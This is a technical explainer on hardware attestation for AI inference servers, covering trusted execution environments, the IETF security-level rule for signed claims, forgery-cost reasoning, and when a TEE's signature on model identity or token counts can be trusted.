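# Security levels in hardware attestation of AI accelerator systems: what a trusted execution environment can vouch for

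## What does hardware attestation prove about an AI server?

In hardware attestation, a computer sends a remote party signed evidence of its identity and state, which the remote party checks before trusting the machine. The signing key is stored in the hardware and the chip's manufacturer vouches for it, so the remote party doesn't have to rely on the operator's claims. Attestation has many uses outside AI. For example, a bank can refuse to transact with a computer that has altered software, and a website can check that a customer's fingerprint reader is sound. On AI servers, attestation mainly protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and customers' prompts, both of which are often on hardware that belongs to someone else.

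Attestation of an AI server usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which uses hardware isolation to protect its code and data from other software on the machine. A TEE can also attest what software it started with. A confidential VM is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's server processors provide confidential VMs through Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's do so through SEV-SNP.

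A successful attestation proves that a genuine chip of a known make recorded hashes of the software it loaded, and that these match hashes the verifier had approved. It does not by itself prove that the software is secure or does what its owner claims.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to send its model's decryption key to a rented server, but only if the server runs approved software in a confidential VM on Intel TDX.

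At the factory, the manufacturer puts a unique secret into each chip's silicon. That secret is later used to certify an attestation key, which signs the evidence.

Next, the server's operator creates the VM. During creation, the TDX module, Intel software that sits between the operator's software and the confidential VMs, hashes the VM's initial contents, as *PAL\*M* (2026) describes. A hash function turns any file into a short number of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file changes the number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same number. A measurement is a hash of code or configuration, recorded by the component that computed it.

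Later stages of start-up add measurements to a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite. If the register holds r and the next component has the hash m, the new value is H(r ‖ m), the hash of the two joined together. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, and a program loaded later cannot erase the record of earlier ones. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a primer from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such registers as tamper-evident records of what has loaded on the chip.

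The company's checking service sends the VM a nonce, a random number that it will never use again. The VM passes the nonce to the TDX module and gets back a report containing measurements of the VM and the TDX module, along with the data the VM supplied, including the nonce. The CPU protects the report with a code that only the same machine can check, so another Intel component checks the report locally and signs it with the attestation key. This produces a "quote" that anyone with the right certificates can verify remotely.

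The checking service then verifies that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, that the measurement matches a known-good reference value, and that the nonce is fresh (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). If all three checks succeed, the company releases the key.

A certificate chain is a series of signed statements, each certifying the key that signed the next. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which pieced together the workings of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip, reports five certificates in the chain for the H100, a data-centre GPU. The lowest covers the attestation key and is signed with the GPU's permanent identity key. The next covers the identity key, and two intermediate certificates link it to NVIDIA's self-signed root certificate.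 The GPU supplies only the lowest two certificates and the driver supplies the others, so a compromised driver could supply a false root. The verifier therefore discards the root it receives and uses its own stored copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The nonce prevents a replay, in which an attacker records a good answer from a clean machine and sends it again after changing the software. The device must have signed the evidence after the verifier created the nonce and before the verifier received the evidence, but the measurements inside may be much older. A server that started three weeks ago can sign three-week-old hashes together with today's nonce, and its state can change again a second after signing. A signed timestamp would be an alternative, but many TEEs have no trusted clock, because the only clock is outside the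 TEE.

An attestation also has to have consequences. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a verifier adds nothing to a system's security if it only logs results where nobody looks. In the example, the consequence of failing the checks is that the server never receives the decryption key.

### Roles, layers and composites

The standard vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, published in January 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The document, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes an architecture for remote attestation procedures (RATS). It is informational, so it defines terms and a model but does not prescribe a protocol.

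The device that produces the evidence is the attester. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier that the device can measure and sign properly, and a reference value provider gives the verifier the known-good measurements. One organisation can hold several roles. In the example above, the company is both verifier and relying party, and NVIDIA is both endorser and reference value provider for its GPUs.

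Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choice. The relying party has to trust the verifier in both models, so it matters who runs it. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a service that checks the evidence from some of Google's own confidential VMs and returns a token, which the customer then compares with its own policy. A customer who relies on the token trusts Google to check its own machines correctly.

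Real machines have several components to measure, and the RATS architecture (Birkholz et al.) describes two ways of combining the measurements. In one, layered attestation, each stage of start-up measures the next before starting it. The architecture gives the example of a device with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The read-only code measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. The final evidence contains one set of claims about the bootloader and another about the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter the claims about itself, so the read-only code either signs them or stores them where the bootloader can't change them. The verifier also examines the bootloader's measurement, because the claims about the kernel are only as reliable as the bootloader that made them. Nothing in the device measures the read-only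 code, so the verifier has to accept it on the manufacturer's endorsement. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

A composite device contains several attesters side by side. The example in *RFC 9334* is a large network router with many slots, each producing evidence about itself. Only the main slot can reach the verifier, so this "lead attester" collects the evidence from the others, adds evidence about the layout of the whole device and sends everything to the verifier. An IETF draft proposes to clarify and extend the definition, because components can form composites in other ways.

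An AI server with a confidential GPU has both structures. Its CPU side starts in layers, while its GPU has a separate start-up chain and can sign its own report, so someone has to combine the two sets of evidence. The rule that a module should not sign claims on behalf of a more secure module also applies here, because the parts differ in how strong an attacker they can withstand.

### The parts of an inference machine

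The processors are the lowest layer. The CPU runs general-purpose code, and one or more GPUs do the model's arithmetic using their own memory. Firmware is the low-level software that gets this hardware running. A GPU has its own firmware, which runs on small control processors inside the chip. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the driver sends some of this firmware to the GPU at start-up, and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it.

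On a rented machine, the next part is the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into virtual machines. In an ordinary set-up, it can read all their memory. Each virtual machine has an operating system, whose core, the kernel, controls memory and devices. The GPU driver runs mostly inside the kernel and sends work to the GPU. The inference server, a program such as vLLM, loads the weights and answers requests. Because the weights are data, a measurement of the software at launch does not cover them unless the machine has been set up to hash them too.

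A confidential VM changes the trust boundary so that it includes only part of this stack. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao in the Linux kernel's documentation, places the VM's bootloader, kernel and ordinary programs inside the boundary and the operator's hypervisor outside it.

| Part | Position when the server uses a confidential VM |
|---|---|
| CPU hardware | Outside the VM, and trusted, because it enforces the isolation |
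| GPU hardware and firmware | Outside the VM; in confidential mode, a second TEE |
| Operator's firmware, hypervisor and operating system | Outside the VM, and untrusted |
| VM's own firmware, bootloader and kernel | Inside |
| GPU driver | Inside |
| Inference server | Inside |
| Weights | Inside while in the VM's memory, then in protected GPU memory |

The operator still creates the VM and loads its firmware, kernel and start-up options. Reshetova and Bilbao treat all of these as untrusted until attestation has established their integrity. Encryption alone would help little, since it would equally protect a VM that the operator had already tampered with. The operator can also deny the VM processor time or shut it off, and the design is not meant to prevent this.

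Attestation evidence can cover the inference server. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system whose attested configuration includes hashes of the permitted software packages and the commands that start them. The packages include the vLLM inference server, which starts only after a GPU check succeeds.

Extending the boundary to the GPU requires further protections, because a GPU can compute only on data that is unencrypted in its own memory, and an operator could intercept data on the PCIe link between the CPU and GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current design, in which the GPU starts in a confidential mode and encryption protects the PCIe link and the NVLink connections between GPUs.

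The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the protection to hold. For a Linux VM on TDX, Intel counts the Intel platform, the TDX module and all the software inside the VM. A confidential GPU adds its own firmware, according to an article in ACM Queue on NVIDIA's design. The Trusted Computing Group says that confidential VMs shrink the trusted computing base. That is true compared with an ordinary server, because the operator's software no longer has to be trusted, but a complete guest operating system is still a lot of code. Gu and colleagues add that the VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the VM also undermines the GPU's protections.

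The word "host" is confusing here because it has two meanings. GPU programmers use it for the CPU side of the machine, including the driver, the operating system and the inference server. Engineers who work on virtual machines use it for the operator's side, as opposed to the guest VM. The two meanings may coincide on a server without a confidential VM. On a server with one, the GPU driver is host software in the programmer's sense but runs in the guest. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes how the project builds NVIDIA's kernel drivers and the attestation program into the guest's own system image. The cloud operator supplies none of these and cannot read or change them once the VM is running.

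However, the fact that software runs inside the VM does not show whose interests it serves. Customers who rent a server choose what runs in the VM, but when customers only use a chatbot, a company makes that choice, and it may also own the data center that houses the server.

### What the signature leaves open

A hash identifies software but provides no evaluation of it. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. Published source code helps if outsiders can also confirm that the measured program was built from it, ideally by building the program themselves and getting an identical file. Gloria Z notes that this is not yet normal practice.

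Software that matches its reference values can still have flaws. Gu and colleagues examined the commands that pass between NVIDIA's driver and an H100 in confidential mode. The GPU and driver encrypted the commands' contents, but most of the metadata was readable in memory that the operator could access. An attacker could alter some of this metadata to make commands repeat, disappear or run in a different order. Measurements would not reveal the problem, because the driver and firmware are the ones that NVIDIA released. After someone finds a serious flaw, vulnerable machines continue to pass attestation until the verifier stops accepting the old version's hash.

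Measurements taken at launch are also weak evidence of what happens afterwards. An attacker who breaks into the running kernel can replace programs or edit configuration files without changing the launch measurement. A program may be present but never run. Settings can matter as much as code, and Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized gaps in what the measurements covered when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system. Software can also work exactly as designed and still not meet its user's expectations. In another of Gloria Z's examples, someone runs an AI assistant in an Amazon enclave and confirms through attestation that it is the version they chose. But the assistant sends prompts to Anthropic's servers, outside the protected enclave.

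An attestation covers only the environment that produced it. The same hypervisor can start a second confidential VM with a different model and no monitoring, without changing the first VM's evidence.

Finally, every check depends on trusting the manufacturer, because outsiders can inspect little of how AMD, Intel or NVIDIA design chips and install keys in them. Anyone who obtained a chip's key, or was able to certify a new one, could in principle, without having the chip, sign valid reports for any software.

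## What is the security-level rule, and why should it hold?

How hard it is to steal a signing key depends on where it is stored. Extracting one from a chip built to withstand physical attack may take a specialist laboratory, whereas anyone who takes over an operating system can usually copy the keys in its memory. Many devices contain parts of both kinds, and a single attestation often carries claims from several parts. Under the security-level rule, a module should not sign claims on behalf of a module more secure than itself.

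*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Mandyam, Lundblade and colleagues, 2021), draft 10 of a planned IETF standard, states the rule. An entity attestation token is a signed message made up of claims, each with a name and a value, such as the version of a device's software or whether its debugging features are off. It can carry evidence from an attester to a verifier, or the verifier's conclusions to a relying party.

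The usual example was a mobile phone. A phone may have an ordinary environment for the operating system and downloaded apps, a TEE for tasks such as matching fingerprints, and a secure element, which is a separate chip with defences against hardware attacks. One token format had to serve all of these, so the draft let manufacturers label each group of claims with the security level of the part it came from.

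### The four levels

Mandyam and colleagues used "security level" to mean the ability to resist attempts to capture the signing key, forge claims or forge whole tokens. They defined four levels.

| Level | What it requires | Examples in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrestricted | Some expectation that the implementer protects the signing keys | An Android app; the phone's Linux system |
| 2. Restricted | No general-purpose environment with app downloads, web browsers or complex office software | A Wi-Fi subsystem, an internet-connected camera, a sensor |
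| 3. Secure restricted | Criteria from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards; good defences against large-scale attacks over a network | TEEs, security based on virtualization |
| 4. Hardware | Substantial defences against an attacker who has captured the device and can take it apart | Secure elements, Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) |

A TPM is a small piece of hardware, either a separate chip or part of the processor, that stores keys and the measurements made at start-up.

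Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of attacker they address as well as in the amount of protection. Level 3 addresses someone who attacks many devices remotely, while Level 4 addresses someone who has one device on a workbench. A company that runs its own data centre is closer to the Level 4 attacker.

A security level of "4" in a token was the manufacturer's rating of its own product. Mandyam and colleagues described the level as "solely a self-claim" and instructed manufacturers to declare the highest level they achieved, but nobody had to check. They also warned that the label could not replace certification under schemes such as FIPS 140 or the Common Criteria, in which independent laboratories test products. The claim was optional, like every other claim in the draft, so a token might not include a level at all.

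### What the rule permits and forbids

A submodule is a part of a device whose claims appear as a separate group inside the token. The draft allowed two kinds. In a non-token submodule, the group is a plain list of claims, and the signature on the surrounding token covers it. A nested token is a complete token that the submodule normally signs with its own key, and the surrounding token carries it intact.

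Under the rule, which applied to the plain lists, a submodule's security level "should always be less than or equal to" that of the module containing it. Mandyam and colleagues wrote that the reverse "makes no sense". A TEE at level 3 could sign for an operating system at level 1, but that operating system should not sign for a TEE. Two modules at the same level could sign for each other.

The passage's example shows what the rule permits, but the wording can suggest the opposite. The example is a TEE that signs claims made by the phone's main operating system, and it is introduced with "An example of this" directly after the sentence about what makes no sense. Anyone who takes "this" to mean that sentence will get the rule backwards and conclude that a TEE must not sign for an operating system. The draft's own levels rule out that reading, because they put a TEE at 3 and a general-purpose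 operating system at 1. A sample token in the draft's appendix confirms this, since its outer part has level 3 and contains plain lists for an Android app and for the phone's Linux system, both at level 1.

The rule was also only advice to designers, so a token that ignored it would still have been valid. IETF documents use "MUST" and "SHOULD" in capitals for formal requirements. In the draft, these words had their special meaning only when capitalized, and the rule used a lower-case "should".

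Nested tokens were exempt. Mandyam and colleagues noted that for them "the opposite may be true", because they usually have more secure keys of their own, and gave an embedded secure element as the example. The sample token also has a secure element's token nested inside the level 3 token. The exemption is consistent with the reason for the rule. If the secure element has signed its own claims, an attacker who controls the outer module can withhold the nested token but cannot change it without invalidating the secure element's signature. The outer signature instead ties the nested token to the rest of the device, so that nobody can substitute a token from another one.

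Another provision in the draft stopped readers from applying the outer module's security level to its submodules. Submodules inherited no claims from the token around them and had to state all of their own explicitly, even the nonce. A level of 3 for the outer module was therefore no evidence of a submodule's level. The same rule applied to debugging tools, which can let a person read or alter a running system's memory. If a token stated that these tools were off in the outer module, a verifier could not assume they were also off in a submodule.

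### From draft to standard

The published standard does not include the rule. Draft 12 of *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, dated February 2022, still had both a security-level claim and a passage on the security levels of submodules (Lundblade, Mandyam and O'Donoghue, 2022). The IETF published the final version in April 2025 as RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard, which has neither (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., 2025). The RFC registers 21 claims, including debug status and software measurements, but not security level.

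The removal therefore happened during those three years. The drafts ended with a log of changes, but the RFC has none, so it does not record who objected to the passage or why. Its section on the trustworthiness of claims, which draft 12 did not list, comes closest to a rationale. There, Lundblade and colleagues say the standard defines what each claim means but requires no particular level of security from whoever makes it, because a document about a message format is not the place for such requirements. For example, the standard requires that a device's permanent identity number never change, but prescribes no defence against an attacker who tries to change it. A recipient has to judge trustworthiness from how the manufacturer built the attester, or from what checks the verifier performed. The same reasoning would count against a security-level claim, and may well be why the claim was removed.

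An appendix headed "Security Level Neutral" advises people who propose new claims to consider whether the claims are useful, and not to exclude a claim because only low-security devices would use it. This doesn't replace the rule, since the appendix is about which claims may exist and the rule was about who should sign them. The two are compatible, and draft 10 contained both the rule and a section with the same heading as the appendix.

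Other parts of the RFC provide some of the information that the old label gave. One claim carries digital letters of approval, which record a device's certifications, so a verifier can consult a certifier's judgement instead of the manufacturer's. Another claim reports whether software measurements matched their reference values. Lundblade and colleagues mention that a TEE might measure the main operating system and hold the reference values for it. The old rule permitted measurement in this direction, although the RFC describes it only as something a device might do.

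The RFC keeps submodules, which still inherit nothing. Besides the plain list and the nested token, it allows a third form, the hash of a list of claims, with the list itself sent separately. Lundblade and colleagues set no requirements for what a submodule represents, but they suggest that profiles may do so. A profile is a document that narrows the general format for one use, for example by stating which claims a token must contain. A profile for AI servers could therefore restore the rule for them. Without such a profile, a token complies with the standard even if an operating system signs the claims about a secure chip.

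Android phones already use a scheme with a similar division. An app can ask the phone's secure hardware to create a key and certify the key's properties. The certificate lists the properties that the secure hardware enforces separately from those that the operating system enforces, and a single signature covers both lists. The certificate also states whether the key is in a TEE or in a separate security chip. The app's identity is in the operating system's list because the operating system supplies it and the secure hardware cannot check it. A bank that distrusts the operating system can still rely on the hardware-enforced list, but it should not trust the app's stated identity merely because secure hardware signed the certificate.

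### The cost of a false claim

The standard no longer contains the rule, so we need an argument for it. Mandyam and colleagues said little more than that the reverse makes no sense, but a short calculation shows why.

Suppose that one component produces a claim and passes it to another, which signs it. An attacker who wants a verifier to accept a false claim has three ways to go about it:

- make the source produce a false claim, at cost S;
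- alter the claim on the path from source to signer, at cost P;
- steal the signer's key or take control of the signer, at cost K.

Any one of these is enough, so a sensible attacker picks the cheapest. The cost of forgery, F, is

F = min(S, P, K).

The source of a claim is the component that produces it, which may not be the component the claim is about. If a TEE itself hashes the operating system, the TEE is the source, and an attacker who has taken over only the operating system cannot choose the hash.

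To illustrate with invented figures, suppose it costs $1,000,000 to break a secure element, $100,000 to break a TEE and $5,000 to break an operating system. Messages between the operating system and the other two pass through the operating system's own drivers, so altering those messages also costs $5,000. The TEE and the secure element communicate over a wire on the circuit board, which costs $60,000 to tamper with.

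| Source of the claim | Signer | S | P | K | Cost of forgery | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure element | Operating system | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Forbidden |
| TEE | Operating system | $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Forbidden |
| Secure element | TEE | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | Forbidden |
| Operating system | Secure element | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | Permitted |
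| Operating system | TEE | $5,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | Permitted |
| TEE | Secure element | $100,000 | $60,000 | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | Permitted |
| Secure element | Itself, in a nested token | $1,000,000 | none | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Exempt |

Swapping the source and signer doesn't change the cost of forging a claim. It costs $5,000 to forge either a claim from the secure element signed by the operating system or a claim from the operating system signed by the secure element, so the direction the rule permits is no more secure than the one it forbids.

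The arrangements differ in how much security they lose. Faking the secure element's claim would have cost an attacker $1,000,000 before the operating system signed it, but only $5,000 afterwards. Faking the operating system's claim would have cost $5,000 already, and the secure element's signature did not reduce that. This difference is the reason for the rule. If the signer is at least as secure as the source (K ≥ S), the signer is never the weakest point, and F = min(S, P). If the signer is less secure than the source, F cannot exceed K, however secure the source is.

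The nested token avoids the loss of protection because the same component produces and signs the claims. The token may still travel through the operating system, but altering the claims on the way would invalidate the signature, so they keep the full $1,000,000 of protection when they reach the verifier.

The calculation also shows that the rule is not sufficient. When the secure element signs the TEE's claim, the rule is satisfied, yet the claim costs only $60,000 to forge because the wire is easier to attack than the TEE. The path must also be as secure as the source to preserve all of the source's strength, but Mandyam and colleagues' rule includes no requirement for paths.

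To enforce the rule, a verifier has to get the signer's level from a source that an attacker cannot alter, such as the manufacturer's certificate for the signing key. Comparing the level of the outer module with the level of each plain list inside is not enough, because the weak signer signs those levels too. An attacker who has taken over an operating system and its key can invent a secure element that the phone does not contain, label its claims as level 4, and raise the operating system's own label to match.

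### A strong signer and a weak source

A secure chip can sign a false report, although people who see the signature may assume that the report is as reliable as the chip. Suppose an attacker has taken over an operating system and makes it falsely report that all security updates are in place. The operating system passes the report to the secure element, which signs it together with a fresh nonce. The signature is genuine, the certificate chain leads back to the manufacturer, and the secure element has worked as designed. It has proved that this chip received this message after the verifier created the nonce, but it had no information about the updates. A signer's evidence is better when it has made the measurement itself.

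Draft 10 had a stricter rule for tokens that include a further public key, for example one the device will use in later transactions. It said that the device "MUST" protect the included key at least as well as the key that signed the token, although a strong module could sign ordinary claims for a weak one. The stricter rule makes sense because a relying party goes on to use the included key on its own. If a secure element certified a key that sat in an operating system's memory, the relying party would make the same mistake of attributing the secure element's strength to everything that key later signed, while an attacker would need only $5,000 to obtain it.

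How much a low forgery cost matters depends on the decision that relies on the claim. Lundblade and colleagues give the example of a relying party that partially trusts a device and allows payments only up to a limit. A claim that costs $5,000 to forge might be good enough for a $50 purchase, but it would be a poor basis for sending a company's most valuable model weights to a rented server.

Even for small purchases, comparing the cost of one forgery with the value of one transaction can be misleading. An attacker who spends $5,000 on an operating system flaw can use it on every phone that runs the same version. An attacker who has to open a secure element in a laboratory pays much of the cost again for each device. F should therefore account for the number of devices that one attack can reach, which a single price per module leaves out.

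The formula also assumes that one successful attack is enough. A verifier can change this by requiring independent evidence. Suppose that the TEE and the secure element could each measure the operating system directly, and that the verifier rejected the device unless both results were good. An attacker would have to break both, for $1,100,000, provided that no single flaw affected them both. More generally, the cost of forgery is the cost of the cheapest set of attacks that together get a false claim accepted:

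F = min over all sufficient sets A of the sum of the costs in A.

When every sufficient set contains a single attack, the rule reduces to the minimum of S, P and K. A second signature from the same source on the same claim does not raise the security level, because an attacker who controls the source still needs only one attack.

Kenneth Biba's integrity model from the 1970s contains much of this logic. It gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. In the strict version, a program may not write to data above its own level or read data below it. The ban on writing upwards corresponds to the security-level rule, since nothing an operating system writes can have a higher level than the operating system itself. The ban on reading downwards goes further and would prevent a TEE from accepting an operating system's claims at all. Biba also described a "low-water-mark" version,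 in which a program may read lower-level data but drops to that data's level when it does. A token with labelled submodules achieves something similar without lowering the TEE's level. The operating system's claims keep their own low level, which works as long as the TEE only copies them into the token and does not act on them.

### The argument tested on a Linux system

The cost argument treats each component as a single unit with a price. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) examines a working system in more detail. The team, from the University of Kansas, the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency, built a Linux machine that filters email passing from a restricted network to a more open one. They treat attestation as a game that the adversary wins if the verifier accepts the machine while some part of it is corrupt.

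The analysis makes three assumptions about what happens when one component measures another. A sound measurer detects a corrupt target. A corrupt measurer can fabricate evidence that passes verification. A sound measurer that depends on a corrupt component can also produce evidence that passes. For example, a corrupt kernel can alter memory so that an intact measuring program running on it measures a file of the attacker's choosing.

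The last two assumptions correspond to the source and the path in the cost argument. They add that subverting a program costs no more than subverting anything it depends on. Even a flawless measuring program costs only as much to subvert as the kernel it runs on.

Thomas and colleagues used software to search for every combination of corruptions and repairs that would let the adversary win. When they placed no limits on the adversary, they found successful attacks, as they expected. They then assumed that the adversary could not corrupt the firmware that starts the machine, change the security policies without first corrupting the kernel, or corrupt anything during start-up or an attestation. The attacks that remained exploited a circular dependency between the kernel and the program that checks it.

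That program, the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), inspects the running kernel for signs of tampering. But LKIM gets its information from the kernel, and the kernel also checks that nobody has replaced LKIM. A corrupted kernel can switch this check off, after which an attacker could install a dummy LKIM that always reports good results. The search found no further attacks under the assumptions that LKIM no longer depended on the kernel for its information and that the adversary could corrupt at most one of the two between start-up and the later measurements. The machine's attestation is therefore sound only against an adversary who cannot exploit the circular dependency between LKIM and the kernel.

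This arrangement resembles what the security-level rule forbids. LKIM's report is useful to a verifier because LKIM is supposed to be more reliable than the kernel it inspects, yet the report depends on the kernel behaving correctly. Signing the report cannot remove that dependence, even though the signing key is in a TPM, a strong module that draft 10 would have placed at level 4.

Protecting that key from misuse was also difficult. The TPM uses the key only if its start-up measurements match an approved configuration. This excludes machines that started with the wrong software, but on a correctly started machine the TPM still has to distinguish the genuine signing program from any other program that sends it a request. Linux has no standard way to identify the requesting program to a TPM. As a stopgap, Thomas and colleagues stored an encrypted copy of the key in a file that only the signing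 program can read, and the program must present that copy with each request. An attacker who controls the kernel, even briefly, could read the file and afterwards request signatures on anything. Forging a signed report would therefore be no harder than breaking the kernel, even though the key would never leave the TPM in readable form.

The paper excludes this attack from both its adversary model and its tests. The prototype also used a software emulation of a TPM, so the tests are evidence about how the parts depend on one another and do not measure how well a real chip resists attack.

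Thomas and colleagues show a benefit of strong signers that the minimum does not capture. If the signing key were in the kernel's memory, an attacker who broke in briefly could copy it and sign false reports from any computer for as long as verifiers accepted the key. With the key in a TPM, the attacker needs continued access to that machine. Both arrangements are equally hard to break once, but the damage is easier to contain with a TPM. They make it a design principle that attestation should not depend on secrets that a temporary corruption could disclose.

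The order of measurement also matters. Suppose a machine hashes a configuration file and then checks its kernel. An attacker who already controls the kernel can supply a clean file for the hash, then restore the bad one and repair the kernel before the check. If the machine checks the kernel first, the attacker has to corrupt it between the two measurements. That interval is short, since a complete attestation took an average of 5.48 seconds over 100 runs, including 5.05 seconds for the kernel check. Breaking the kernel within a few seconds, at a moment the verifier chooses, may be much harder than breaking it with no time limit. The paper therefore recommends measuring each component before the ones that depend on it.

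They propose a design for AMD's SEV-SNP that would remove the circular dependency, but they have not built it. SEV-SNP can divide a confidential VM's memory into up to four privilege levels, with level 0 the most powerful. The kernel would run at level 2 and LKIM at level 3. LKIM could read the kernel's memory but not change it, and the kernel would have no access to LKIM's memory. LKIM would therefore have less privilege than the kernel it measures and still be harder for an attacker in the kernel to reach. So a module's security level is different from its privilege, and attestation depends mainly on whether an attacker who controls one part can alter the other.

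A confidential VM is hard to place in one of the four levels for the same reason. Its hardware isolation suggests level 3, but it may run a complete general-purpose operating system, which draft 10's example placed at level 1. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux inside a TDX or SEV virtual machine is protected from other software on the platform but is as vulnerable as any other Linux system to malicious input that it processes. An attacker on the operator's side of the boundary would have to defeat the processor's isolation to falsify the VM's claims, but an attacker who can send the VM a network request may need only a flaw in the software that handles it.

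## When does a TEE's signature on another program's claim mean anything?

A TEE's signature on a message shows that the TEE signed it, but whether the message is likely to be true depends on how the TEE obtained it. The TEE may have computed the claim itself, for example by hashing a program's code (a measured claim). The claim may be about data that passed through the TEE (an observed claim), or another program may have told the TEE what to sign (a relayed claim). One signature can cover all three kinds of claim, and a verifier who treats them alike will trust some of them too much.

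Suppose a server claims that it ran the model with hash X and produced 1.2 million tokens. These tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads or writes, so we will call the signed message from the last section an "attestation token" from now on. The server's TEE holds a signing key and a small reporting program. An attacker, who may be the operator, controls the inference server, which initially runs outside the TEE.

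### Relayed claims

In the simplest arrangement, the inference server sends the TEE a message containing X and the number 1.2 million, and the reporting program signs it together with the verifier's nonce. The attacker can put any hash and any number in the message, so the verifier can conclude only that the TEE received it and signed it after the verifier created the nonce. The same was true of the secure element that signed a false report about updates.

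Android once had a similar problem, although without the signature. Android's *Key and ID attestation* explains that in an early version, apps and remote servers could not reliably check that a key was in secure hardware. The program that managed keys loaded a hardware abstraction layer, software that connects the operating system to the hardware, and accepted whatever that layer reported. Android 7.0 added key attestation so that apps and servers could check a signed certificate instead.

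### Observed claims

Suppose that customers' encrypted connections end inside the TEE. The reporting program decrypts each request, passes it to the inference server, and counts the tokens in the response before sending it on. A verifier that trusts this program to count correctly may conclude that 1.2 million tokens of text passed through the TEE.

The attacker can no longer make up a total without supplying the text, but text is easy to supply from a smaller model, stored responses or a script that talks to fake customers. The attacker can also make the total too low by answering some customers over a connection that avoids the TEE. Even an honest operator's server may generate more text than the TEE counts, because some models write long intermediate reasoning that never reaches the customer. The TEE counts only the text that passes through it, so the verifier can treat that count as the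 whole server's total only if other evidence shows that everything the model generates takes that path.

Observing the inference server's responses also gives the TEE no evidence that the model was X. The server could include the hash X in every response, and the TEE would observe the hash but still only relay the server's claim about the model.

### Measured claims

To check the model, the TEE could read the weights file on disk and hash it. The attacker cannot choose the result, so if the hash matches model X's, the TEE read the weights of model X. But the attacker can leave the correct file on the disk and load a different one, so the hash does not show which model the server ran.

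The measurement supports the claim only if the TEE hashes the same copy of the weights that the server uses. One way to arrange this is to run the inference server inside the TEE, which would then be a confidential VM. Start-up code hashes the inference server and records the result before starting it. The inference server copies the weights into protected memory, hashes that copy and stops if the result is not X. The verifier can then conclude that a known program started with the right weights, but still needs separate evidence about any GPU that does the calculations.

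The token count is harder to vouch for, because the TEE computes these hashes before the model has generated anything. The inference server has to keep the count and ask for a signature on it, so the hardware is still signing a relayed claim. This is much better evidence than the relayed claim from the inference server outside the TEE, because the verifier knows which program produced the number and can read its code to see how it counts. An operator who controls only the machine outside the TEE cannot change the count, but an attacker who breaks into the running inference server can report any number, and the launch measurements will still be correct.

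| Arrangement | What an attacker who controls the inference server can falsify about the model | What the attacker can falsify about the token count |
|---|---|---|
| The inference server tells the TEE | Everything | Everything |
| Responses pass through the TEE | Everything | The source of the text, and the total if there is another path |
| The TEE hashes a weights file on disk | Which model the server runs, but not the file's hash | Everything |
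| The TEE hashes the inference server, which checks the weights before use | Which model runs after the break-in, but not the launch measurement | Everything reported after the break-in |

### Conditions for a meaningful claim

The last arrangement in the table gives a verifier good evidence only if, among other conditions, the program is measured before it starts running. A program that is already running may be able to give the measurer a clean copy of itself or modify the code that does the measuring.

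The program must also be unable to alter the record afterwards, as when the record is kept in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. If the record is an ordinary log in the program's own memory, an attacker who takes over the program can rewrite it before the TEE signs it.

The signature has to cover a fresh nonce. RFC 9711 (Lundblade et al.), the standard for attestation tokens, requires every use to have some protection against replay and a nonce to contain at least 64 bits of randomness. This randomness makes it impractical to collect signed answers in advance. As with launch measurements, though, a fresh signature can cover old claims, so the inference server could submit yesterday's count with the new nonce. To get a current count, a verifier has to know from the program's code that the program reads the counter after the nonce arrives.

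The attestation token must record where each claim came from, or the verifier cannot distinguish a hash the TEE computed from a number someone typed in.

Finally, the verifier has to trust the measured program to report truthfully, so someone has to read its source code and confirm that the measured file was built from it. If a configuration file can switch off counting for some customers, the measurement has to include that file too. It also has to include any other software in the TEE that can request a signature. For example, if the confidential VM accepts remote logins, a person who logs in could submit a false count without changing the inference server.

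When all of these conditions hold, the easiest way to falsify the count is usually to break into the program after it starts, so a stronger signing chip would not make falsifying it any harder.

### Labelling claims by origin

RFC 9711 provides one model for showing where claims came from. Lundblade and colleagues separate claims about software according to who created their contents:

- Manifests are descriptions that come from the software's manufacturer. The device passes them on unchanged.
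- Measurements come from processes on the device that hash the software, list it or examine it in some other way.
- Measurement results report how measurements compared with reference values. The possible results are success, failure, comparison not run, and measurement absent.

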